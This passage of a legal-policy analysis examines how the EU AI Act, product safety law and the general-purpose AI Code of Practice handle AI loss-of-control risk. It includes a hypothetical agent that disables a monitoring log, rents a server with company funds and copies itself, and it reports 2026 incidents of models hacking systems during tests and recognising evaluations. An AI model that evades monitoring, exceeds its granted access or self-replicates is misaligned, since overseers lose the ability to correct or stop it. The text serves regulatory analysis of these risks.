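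All three problems make a chain's estimate too low. But a short chain, or a single guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith makes this point in defence of the chain method, and adds that some events do require many conditions. If the six premises left out a safeguard that would stop nine disasters in ten, the true figure would be 0.5%. With two such safeguards it would be about 1 in 2,000, which is still rated serious, and with three about 1 in 20,000, which drops the rating to high.

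Vague premises can also push the estimate up. Two people may agree that building safe systems is "much harder" and mean different things by it. A reader may accept premise 4 while thinking of many expensive accidents that add up to $1 trillion, and then judge premise 5 while thinking of a single AI system already close to taking over. Multiplying the probabilities gives a figure for a sequence of events that the reader never considered as a whole. Carlsmith admits that the premises are not precise enough for a proper forecast. He is also wary of the argument in general because it describes "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about AI too, which may have influenced his figures.

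Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers of the report for their probabilities. The highest was above 77% and the lowest was 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, which is a low risk on the grid. The reviewers had read the same argument and estimated the same premises, yet their answers differed by a factor of almost four million. Breaking the argument into a chain of premises shows where they disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

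### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that these estimates should not guide policy. They consider three possible foundations for a probability. The first is a group of similar events, which AI extinction risk lacks, whereas insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar drivers. The second is a theory, and nobody has one for AI comparable to the physics that astronomers combine with observation to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact. The third is personal judgement, which Kapoor and Narayanan see little reason to trust here, even from people who forecast well in other areas.

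Their reason is that nobody can check forecasts of very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of possible disasters a 1% probability and another gives each 0.01%. If the first is right and the disasters are independent, we would have to track about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one happen. Superforecasters earned that title on questions about elections and prices that are settled within months, and their skill may not carry over to events that have never happened.

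There is some evidence that such numbers are easy to get wrong. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction from AI, those who answered in percentages typically gave a few per cent. Those who first saw examples of rare events, and answered in odds, typically gave far less than one in a million. On the grid, the format of the question alone would change the risk from serious to low. The survey does not show that experts are as easily influenced, but they too usually answer in percentages.

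Kapoor and Narayanan add an argument about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's feeling expressed as a number is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about AI.

One reply is that nobody can avoid estimates. Carlsmith writes that our actions often "express 'bets'" about the future even if we make no explicit forecast. A government that does nothing because the 5% estimate is unreliable is acting as if the probability were low, and it has no better evidence for that. Carlsmith also prefers a rough number to a phrase such as "significant risk" because other people can disagree with a number precisely. This is a good reason to publish such estimates, but a weaker reason to base a law on them.

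Product safety law already accepts expert guesses. If an authority rejected every probability that wasn't based on a record of similar cases, it could not assess a new type of battery. But the experts it consults have seen other batteries catch fire, and the authority finds out within a few years whether its guesses were accurate. Experts estimating the probability that AI causes extinction have no similar cases to draw on, and nobody will find out within a few years whether their guesses were accurate, so Kapoor and Narayanan point to a real difference.

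The better reply is that the grid works without a precise number. The level is the same whether the true probability is 0.4% or 10%, so ordinary error hardly matters. An estimate of 5% would have to be 500 times too high to change the rating. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that an error shared by all the forecasters might be that large, as the survey of the public suggests. Their argument is therefore strongest against uses that need an accurate figure, such as calculating how many billions a precaution is worth. It does not support a low rating, because numbers too unreliable to show that a risk is high cannot show that it is low either. An authority would still need more than the number, because the EU courts do not accept a purely hypothetical risk as a reason to act.

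### Models with measurable parts

Some researchers are trying to replace guesses about the whole danger with estimates of parts that people can test. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts estimate how these quantities change as AI systems score higher on hacking tests. They give their figures separately, see each other's reasons and may then revise their figures. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of losses.

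In an invented example, 100 groups each make five attacks a year, 4% of the attacks succeed and each success costs €2 million, so the expected loss is €40 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 150 and the success rate to 6%, the expected loss rises to €90 million, so AI adds €50 million a year. Such a model includes the size of the loss and the number of attacks, which the EU grid leaves out. Its weakest part is the link between a test score and what criminals achieve in practice, which experts still have to judge.

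To estimate the risk of loss of control, researchers could begin by measuring the abilities an AI system would need before it could happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests tracking whether AI systems can copy themselves or resist shutdown, and how often and why they use such abilities. The results would supply figures for some steps of a harm scenario. However, Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so a low rate of dangerous behaviour in the laboratory may not apply to ordinary use.

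Another approach does not use the chain. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws on a systems engineering method that attributes accidents to inadequate control, such as a missing instruction or feedback that arrives too late. An engineer can use the method to find and correct a weak point without estimating a probability. For example, an operator might learn what an AI agent has done only after it has finished. But the method does not produce the number required for the EU grid.

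Cyberattacks happen every day, so SaferAI's experts could draw on past cases for several of their figures. There is no such record for severe loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence is still missing, including detailed threat models and estimates of uncertainty. They also warn that dangerous capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand, in which case testing each one separately would not show how likely they are to cause harm together.

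## Where loss of control falls outside the legal concepts

Almost any published estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe counts as a serious risk on the risk grid, so low probability does not exclude loss of control from product safety law, though other legal concepts might. Before anyone estimates a probability under the AI Act, the danger must come from a system that the Act covers, and a company must be responsible for that system and able to correct it.

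### The test and the scenario

Some limits of product law depend on a number, such as how many severity levels the grid has. One death and a billion deaths get the same severity, but the European Commission could change that by adding levels. Other limits depend on how broadly a court reads a word such as "use". A limit is structural if neither a different number nor a broader reading would remove it.

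The broader reading must be one that a court could plausibly adopt. The test also applies to the law as it stands, so a short amendment could remove some structural limits.

Suppose that in 2028 an AI company with an office in Paris uses an agent to write and test code for its next model. The agent runs on the company's own general-purpose model, and only employees use it. Its instructions forbid it from changing the monitoring software or using computers outside the company. One night it switches off a monitoring log that was slowing its work, rents a server through a company account and copies itself there. The copy makes further copies, and the staff notice three days later.

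### Intended purpose and misuse

The Act's requirements on risk management, human oversight and corrective action apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Writing research code is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and the agent is not a safety component of a lift or a medical device. The Commission cannot add AI research to the list by itself, because additions must fall within the eight existing areas. The Parliament and the Council could add it by amending the Act.

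The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, partly for this reason. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model can be dangerous whatever its intended use.

A small change would make the agent high-risk under Annex III, which includes systems that assign work to employees based on their individual behaviour. If the agent also assigned tasks to the researchers according to how quickly each had worked in the past, the requirements for high-risk systems would apply, even though this function has nothing to do with the danger. We assume from here on that the agent has this function, to show how the requirements would work.

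The risk management duties in the European Commission's *Article 9*, as amended in 2026, cover a system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Both terms seem to require a user, but when the agent copies itself, nobody is using it to make copies. The European Union's definition also covers misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, but the scenario involves no other system. CEN-CENELEC's notes on the definition also do not cover a system that departs from its instructions without any prompting.

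A lawyer could reply that the scenario requires no misuse. The researchers are using the agent as intended, and the danger arises during that use. The copies are a consequence of it, much as a fire that starts in a toaster and spreads to the house next door is a consequence of making toast. After the incident of 2026, the company could hardly argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

This reading stretches the concept of use only slightly, so the concept is not a structural limit. It may still be a practical limit, because a team that looks for hazards by asking what users might do wrong can easily miss an agent that does something no user asked for.

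### Use before sale

Most product safety duties begin when a company places a product on the market. That is usually early enough, because a prototype chair in a workshop can hurt only the few people who use it. An AI agent with an internet connection can do harm from inside the company, possibly for months before any sale. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use such systems to develop their successors, with less and less human oversight and where regulators cannot see it.

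The best legal reply is that the Act also applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that a company does this when it gives its employees in the EU access to its own agent. The company may also be covered as a deployer, because its EU staff use the agent. The Act also covers a system abroad if people in the EU use its output, for instance if engineers in Paris build on code written by an agent in California.

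The Act applies to a general-purpose model, such as the one inside the agent, only once a provider places it on the market. According to the Act's preamble, a company that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The preamble makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that develops the company's next commercial model would probably not qualify for this exception.

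Article 2 of the Act, which sets its scope, also has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because the preamble distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. To separate the two, Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception on a small scale, but not an agent that speeds up the training of the next product. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. Pure science can also be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a method that starts as an experiment may end up in the next commercial model.

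Article 2(8) excludes all research, testing and development before a company first sells a system or puts it into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The table applies Pistillo's interpretation to the agent.

| What the company does with the agent | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Trains it and tests it in the laboratory | Excluded |
| Tests it in real-world conditions | Not excluded |
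| Lets staff in the EU use it to develop products | Probably covered, as own use |
| Uses it abroad and sends the results to staff in the EU | Probably covered, because of its output |
| Uses it abroad, with no staff or results in the EU | Not covered |
| Builds and uses it solely for scientific research | Exempt |

The exclusion of laboratory work is the most troubling of these results, because the AI agents that broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did so during training and tests. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as testing a system for its intended purpose in order to gather data. Nobody intended the break-ins, so it is hard to argue that an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test has turned it into a test in real-world conditions.

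Whether the Act covers internal use therefore depends on interpretation, and Pistillo concludes that the question is still open. The Act expressly excludes earlier laboratory work, and a court cannot remove that exclusion through interpretation. The separate rules for the most capable models do cover development. California avoided the uncertainty about internal use by passing Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

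### Hazards that tests do not reveal

An engineer can assume that a chair's hinge will hold about as well in someone's kitchen as it did in a test, but an AI system may behave differently in ordinary use. Article 9 requires tests against preset thresholds, and this possibility makes those tests less reliable.

Suppose the company will accept the agent trying to copy itself on at most one working day in 1,000. It runs 10,000 simulated days without an attempt, so the upper 95% confidence limit for the daily probability is about 3 in 10,000, well below the threshold. But if the agent recognised 9,000 of those days as tests and behaved differently because of it, only the other 1,000 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000, above the threshold. If it recognised all of them, the tests provide no evidence about ordinary use. The company may not know how many days the agent recognised.

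European regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. EU law already banned such software, and from 2017 the EU also required emissions tests on the road. Article 9 similarly allows tests in real-world conditions and requires the provider to evaluate data from actual use. It does not prevent the provider from also examining the model's internal workings.

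The comparison with Volkswagen is reassuring about the law but less so about whether investigators could get the evidence. Engineers wrote the car software deliberately, so investigators could find the code and the people responsible. Road tests also helped, because the cars could not easily recognise them. An AI company, by contrast, may not know that its agent behaves differently in tests. The limit is therefore scientific, since the legal text leaves room for a better test if researchers can find one.

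### Risks that design cannot reduce

Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. This is fair for most products. For example, the provider of exam-marking software can do little if a country gives exams too much weight.

For loss of control, the restriction could have a perverse effect. The less anyone knows about preventing a danger, the less the provider would have to do about it. A danger with no known remedy would be excluded from the process, so it could not make the residual risk unacceptable, and Article 9 would not stop the provider from using the system.

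How much of the risk Article 9 excludes depends on how one reads it. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping in a year, and the company can halve this by restricting the agent's internet access. On a narrow reading, Article 9 covers only the half that the company can remove. On a broad reading, it covers the whole risk because design can mitigate it, and the company must judge whether the remaining 1 in 2,000 is acceptable. The broad reading is better because residual risk is what remains after protective measures, and under the narrow reading the duty to assess it would apply to almost nothing.

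On the broad reading, the risk of escape stays within Article 9 because the company can reduce it, even if nobody knows how to train an agent that never acts against its instructions. The company can do so by denying the agent access to payment accounts, storing the logs where the agent cannot change them or blocking large transfers of data.

The gradual handover of decisions to AI is harder to reduce by design. If a bank lets software set its lending policy because its competitors do the same, the software's developer has little influence over that choice. But the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires a provider to help the people overseeing a system remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Such a warning might reduce the risk slightly, which could be enough for Article 9 to cover it.

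Article 9(3) is therefore mainly a drafting problem, and is a structural one only for dangers that no measure works against. The word "reasonably" may cause more trouble in practice. The company could argue that cutting the agent off from the internet is unreasonable because it would make the agent much less useful, and the Act does not specify how much usefulness a provider must give up.

### Many systems and many companies

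Article 9 requires each provider to make the risk of its own system acceptable. Suppose that 100 companies each run an agent with a yearly probability of 1 in 20,000 of causing a fatal accident. On the risk grid, a product with that probability over its lifetime is a high risk, one level below serious. The probability that at least one agent causes such an accident in a year is about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the threshold for a serious risk.

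A stricter limit for each company could solve this particular problem. An AI regulator could set an acceptable total risk and divide it among companies, as aviation engineers do among types of failure. But the regulator would have to know roughly how many companies there will be, and the Act's rules on high-risk systems do not make anyone responsible for the total.

Such a calculation doesn't help when the danger comes from a combination of systems. If the escaped agent cannot pass an identity check, it might pay another company's agent to rent servers for it. Both agents might have passed every test when tested alone. The definition of misuse mentions interaction with other AI systems, so each company should consider the combinations it can foresee. But neither company can test every agent that its own might interact with, and those agents change with every update.

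Competition creates a different difficulty. Kierans and colleagues write that it gives AI companies an incentive to race ahead with less thorough safety work. Suppose that companies A and B share a market worth 100, and each can release its agent now or spend three more months testing it. If only one releases now, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both release now or both wait, they get 50 each. Each early release adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each company 500, so it adds an expected loss of 5 for each company.

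| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | A 50, B 50 | A 25, B 65 |
| A releases now | A 65, B 25 | A 40, B 40 |

Whatever B does, A gets 15 more by releasing now, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release now and get 40, although both would have got 50 by testing first. The table also leaves out the harm a disaster would do to other people.

Product safety law is a standard remedy for such a race. If both companies have to spend the three months on tests, neither loses its market to the other. This works only if the requirement is roughly the same for everyone. Under the draft standard prEN 18228, each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company under pressure could choose lenient ones.

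Requirements that apply to all providers can reduce the pressure to cut corners. But a duty concerning one provider's system cannot be read as a duty to manage the total risk from all providers' systems, so this limit is structural. Environmental law addresses a similar problem by capping each country's total emissions of certain pollutants, in addition to regulating individual cars and power plants.

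### Corrective action without control

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaks the rules to immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. *Article 79* lets a national authority require such action, and restrict or ban the system if the provider does not do enough. For general-purpose models, *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

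All of these measures require someone who can still carry them out. The company in the scenario can switch off the original agent and cancel the server it pays for, but it cannot disable copies it cannot find.

Suppose every copy makes another one every six hours. After three days, one copy has become 2^12, or 4,096. If the company, the hosting firms and the police find and delete 99% of them, 41 remain, and within about 40 hours there are again more than 4,000. By contrast, even a partial recall of folding chairs prevents many injuries, because the chairs still in use do not multiply. Real copies could not keep growing at this rate, because they would eventually run short of money and computers, but the deletion would still have to be faster than the copying.

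One reply is that the Act requires a way to stop the system before anyone loses control of it. The oversight measures must, as appropriate and proportionate, let people halt a high-risk system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. According to the Act's preamble, a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override. The Act's *Recital 110*, which concerns general-purpose models, also includes "self-replicating" models in its list of risks.

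A stop button is useful only if someone knows when to press it. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) criticised the oversight rules in the draft Act on this ground. People cannot check every output of a large system, and a sample may miss the rare outputs that matter most. Even if they notice a problem, they may react too slowly. If the agent takes a million actions a day, five of them to copy itself, and the staff check 1,000 at random, the chance that they check at least one of the five is about 0.5%. Automatic alarms would do better than random checks, but the agent in the scenario had switched off part of the monitoring.

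The rules on notification deal with an escaped copy better than the rules on removal do. A copy that has not yet harmed anyone is probably not a "serious incident", because the definition requires actual harm of certain kinds. But a provider that knows its system presents a risk must investigate the causes and inform the authorities immediately, so the authorities should hear of the escape before anyone is hurt. They could then ask hosting firms and the police for help, although these would mostly be using powers from other laws.

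This is the most clearly structural limit in the scenario. A legislature can require a company to attempt a recall, but it cannot restore the company's control over the agent. An amendment could only move the duty earlier, for example by prohibiting companies from using such an agent until they have shown that they can find and shut down every copy. The existing duties are adequate in milder cases, where people lose control of a system briefly and can still disconnect it.

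### The reply from system safety

Many safety engineers would object that accidents caused by a loss of control are not new. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents in complex systems generally happen because nobody kept the system within safe limits, and that they can happen even when every part works as designed. One example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its software probably treated a jolt from the unfolding legs as contact with the ground and shut off the engines too early. The sensors were not broken, and the software followed its specification.

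Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has applied Leveson's approach to AI and argues that safety depends on the whole arrangement of software, people and institutions, so nobody can establish it by examining a model alone. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, argues that developers should assess AI systems for a defined setting, as they would any other safety-critical system. If Khlaaf is right, the Act's reliance on intended purpose is a strength, because nobody can judge how dangerous an agent is without knowing what it has access to.

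Leveson's method, STPA, shows how such an analysis would deal with the scenario. The analysts first draw a diagram of who controls what, then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table lists these ways for the command to stop the agent.

| How a command can be unsafe | The command to stop the agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent has switched off a log, so the staff see no reason to act |
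| Someone gives it when it does harm | The staff stop the agent halfway through a security update and leave the network open |
| It comes too early or too late | The staff stop the agent after it has copied itself |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The staff block internet access but restore it while a copy is still running |

Each row leads to a safety requirement. For instance, the company should store the log on a computer that the agent cannot change.

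There is some evidence that these methods work for AI. Kierans and colleagues report that researchers have applied STPA to machine learning, along with failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that lists how each part could fail and what would follow. The researchers found that both methods revealed hazards involving people and organisations as well as software, but that developers also had to keep monitoring the systems after release. Kierans and colleagues add that researchers are adapting the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, from nuclear power and other industries.

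Formal hazard analysis can fail when an organization ignores the findings. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged officials and operators to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge", so serious problems persisted even though the formal procedures were in order. An AI company could likewise complete every row of an STPA table and ignore what it had learned.

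The system safety reply shows that engineers do have concepts for an agent that escapes control. It also supports the broader readings of the Act, because Article 9 does not prescribe a method, so a provider could use STPA to comply. Analysts can even include competitors and regulators in the diagram, which might reveal how commercial pressure weakens the tests. But a better method does not extend the law's scope. Article 2(8) would still exclude laboratory work, and the total risk from all companies would still be nobody's responsibility.

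An agent also differs from a lander in that it may work around its controls. Security specialists are used to intelligent opponents, but they can usually guess reasonably well what an attacker wants and can do. The developer of a new agent may not know either. In Leveson's theory, people need an accurate picture of a process to control it safely, and the company in the scenario did not have one for three days. Under this theory, the company therefore has a reason not to run the agent with so much access until the company has an accurate picture of what the agent is doing.

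## Separate rules for the most capable AI models

An agent that writes research code is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, but the model inside it may fall under Chapter V of the Act, which regulates general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks). Chapter V gives providers of the most capable models extra duties. These duties depend on what a model can do, regardless of what its provider intends it for.

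### Systemic risk

The extra duties apply to models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) sets three conditions for such a risk:

- it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
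- it can spread at scale through the companies and users that build on the model.

"Risk" still has the meaning given in Article 3(2). The new element is scale, which the risk grid leaves out. A flaw in a model can appear on the same day in thousands of products built on it, whereas a weak hinge injures people one at a time.

The first condition is relative. A model that is among the most advanced in 2026 will not be in 2030, although it will be just as useful to an attacker. The Act partly avoids this problem by using a fixed amount of computing power as a shortcut. Under Article 51, a model presumably has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations). Engineers estimate this number from the model's parameters, or weights, and the tokens, or word fragments, it learns from:

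operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would exceed it, at 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold, or after learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may do so, for example, after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that needs only a simple majority to issue an alert, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

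### The duties in Article 55

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

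The second duty avoids several of the difficulties in Article 9. It does not depend on an intended purpose or on misuse, it expressly includes risks from development, and it is not limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design. However, Article 55 does not specify how low the risk has to be.

Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, gives examples of systemic risk, including "unintended issues of control" over a model's alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that affects up to an entire city. The drafters therefore had catastrophic risk in mind, but perhaps not existential risk. This hardly limits the law, because the preamble is not binding and the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to society as a whole.

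### The Code of Practice

Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems but not on general-purpose models, so the code is the main source of detail. It was published on 10 July 2025 and is a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. It does not give the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, and its introduction says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

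The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a process for managing systemic risks. A company that signs the chapter identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process.

The Code requires providers to assess four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition sets no minimum amount of damage, so it covers everything from a brief deviation to a permanent loss of control.

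Appendix 1 lists possible sources of such a risk. Some are capabilities, such as evading human oversight, self-replicating and recognising tests. Others are propensities, or tendencies, such as seeking power or colluding with other AI systems. A third group concerns the model's surroundings, including its access to tools and the level of human oversight. An engineer working through these lists would identify the risk of the escaping agent from the previous section without having to imagine a user misusing it.

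Under the appendix, a risk is also more likely to count as systemic if the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, happens too fast for countermeasures, or sets off further harm. Unlike the EU's severity scale, which is based on whether one victim can recover, this list concerns whether society can recover.

#### Scenarios and estimates

The company has to develop scenarios of how each risk might happen. Under the Code, the company decides how many to write and how detailed to make them, and there is no equivalent of the five-step limit in the product safety method.

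Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm. The company may express it in words or numbers, and as a score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution. All three of the Code's worked examples are scores or matrices, so they have the problems that Cox found. For instance, a top row of "damage above €1 billion" in a company's matrix would have no upper limit, like severity level 4 on the grid. A probability distribution would avoid this problem, but the company does not have to use one.

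This still improves on the grid in one respect, because the company can choose a scale that covers the full severity of the harm. But two companies may choose different scales, so their estimates may not be comparable.

#### Tiers and the decision to proceed

Whether the company may go ahead depends on more than the estimate. Under Measure 4.1, the company must divide each of the four compulsory risks into measurable tiers, defined by what the model can do. The definitions may also include risk estimates and the model's propensities. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

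When a model reaches a tier, the company usually has to add safeguards rather than automatically stop developing or offering it. For example, *Example Safety and Security Framework* (METR, 2025), a template for an imaginary company, defines a tier for cyberattacks as the ability to solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need strong protection against theft of the model's weights. Before offering it to the public, the company would also have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities.

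The company must also add a safety margin. Suppose tests show that a model can solve three-hour problems. The company expects this figure to double before the next assessment, and past tests have found only two-thirds of a model's true ability:

3 hours × 2 × 1.5 = 9 hours

The company should then treat the model as having reached the eight-hour tier. Without the margin, it would place the model well below that tier. The margin also has to allow for safeguards that fail or that someone switches off, which this calculation leaves out.

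Under Measure 4.2, the company goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access, or withdrawing or recalling the model. Product safety law has no comparable duty to stop developing an unsold product. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. That makes it harder to loosen the standard for a finished model, although a company can revise its tiers if it records the reasons and informs the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

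### The escaping agent under the Code

The table shows how these rules apply to the company in Paris whose agent switched off a log and copied itself to a rented server, assuming that the company has signed the Code and that its model has systemic risk.

| Difficulty under the product rules | Under Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|
| The Act does not treat research code as a high-risk use | The use does not matter |
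| Article 9 starts from use and misuse | The company must also study what the model tends to do by itself |
| A model may behave well only in tests | The company must use methods that minimise deception during tests, and normally hire outside evaluators |
| An escape that has hurt nobody is probably not a serious incident | The company reports a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage within five days |
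| Nobody can recall copies they cannot find | Still true, but the company must keep a register of every stored copy and isolate the model from other systems |
| The provider decides what risk is acceptable | Still true |
| Nobody is responsible for the total risk from all companies | Still true, though the AI Office receives every signatory's reports |

The Code also requires more current knowledge than the draft standard for high-risk systems, which lets a provider leave out experimental research. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so a provider that signs the Code would have to consider a new laboratory finding even before anyone has repeated the experiment.

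The most important feature the Code keeps from product law is that the provider sets the criteria. The provider must justify them to the AI Office, which can disagree, but no text contains a figure such as the grid's 1 in 10,000. Two companies with equally dangerous models could still reach opposite decisions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories make a related criticism. They argue that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check those declarations.

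The Code also partly measures safety by comparison with models already on sale. A company can skip some steps, including outside evaluation, for a model that is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model". Any model that went on sale before the Code's publication can serve as a reference if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Product law makes a similar comparison for knives, but people have used knives for far longer than the few years that the oldest of these models had been on sale when the Code was published.

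### How one company defines its tiers

Most leading developers already had their own safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks for five of eight companies. The three without one are DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, all of which are Chinese.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two levels for "instrumental reasoning", which covers a model's awareness of its own situation and its ability to get round oversight unnoticed. A model reaches the first level when these abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The main safeguard at this level is automated monitoring of the reasoning the model writes down as it works. A model reaches the second level when monitoring its output is no longer enough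 to rule out that it would undermine control in this way. The company describes its approach to this danger as exploratory.

The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the company, since a model moves up a level when evidence is lacking. But neither definition contains a number, so a model's level depends heavily on which tests the company chooses and what it considers significant. METR's eight-hour tier is easier for an outsider to check.

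The first level also depends on people being able to read a model's reasoning. According to Uuk, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If that trend continues, a model could reach the second level without becoming more capable, because the safeguard for the first has stopped working.

### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

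A company that does not sign the Code still has all the duties in Article 55 and has to show by other means that it fulfils them. It must still assess loss of control, but it is not bound by the Code's specific promises, such as the promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. To hold the company to the same terms, the AI Office would have to argue that Article 55 itself requires them.

Even signatories may disagree about what they have promised. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code distinguishes four jobs:

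- overseeing how the company manages risk;
- managing the risk itself;
- supporting and monitoring those who manage it;
- giving the board assurance that the process works.

The report interprets these duties, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist. Under the Code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. This separation gives the executive less reason to overlook problems than officials and operators had before the Fukushima disaster.

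### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Since 10 August 2026, an implementing regulation has set out how the Commission gets access to a model for its own evaluation and how it conducts proceedings that may end in a fine.

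The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

By then the incident at OpenAI had occurred, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune reported this on 31 July). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about the OpenAI incident in September, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October the AI Office asked both companies for information because it had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin,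 2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

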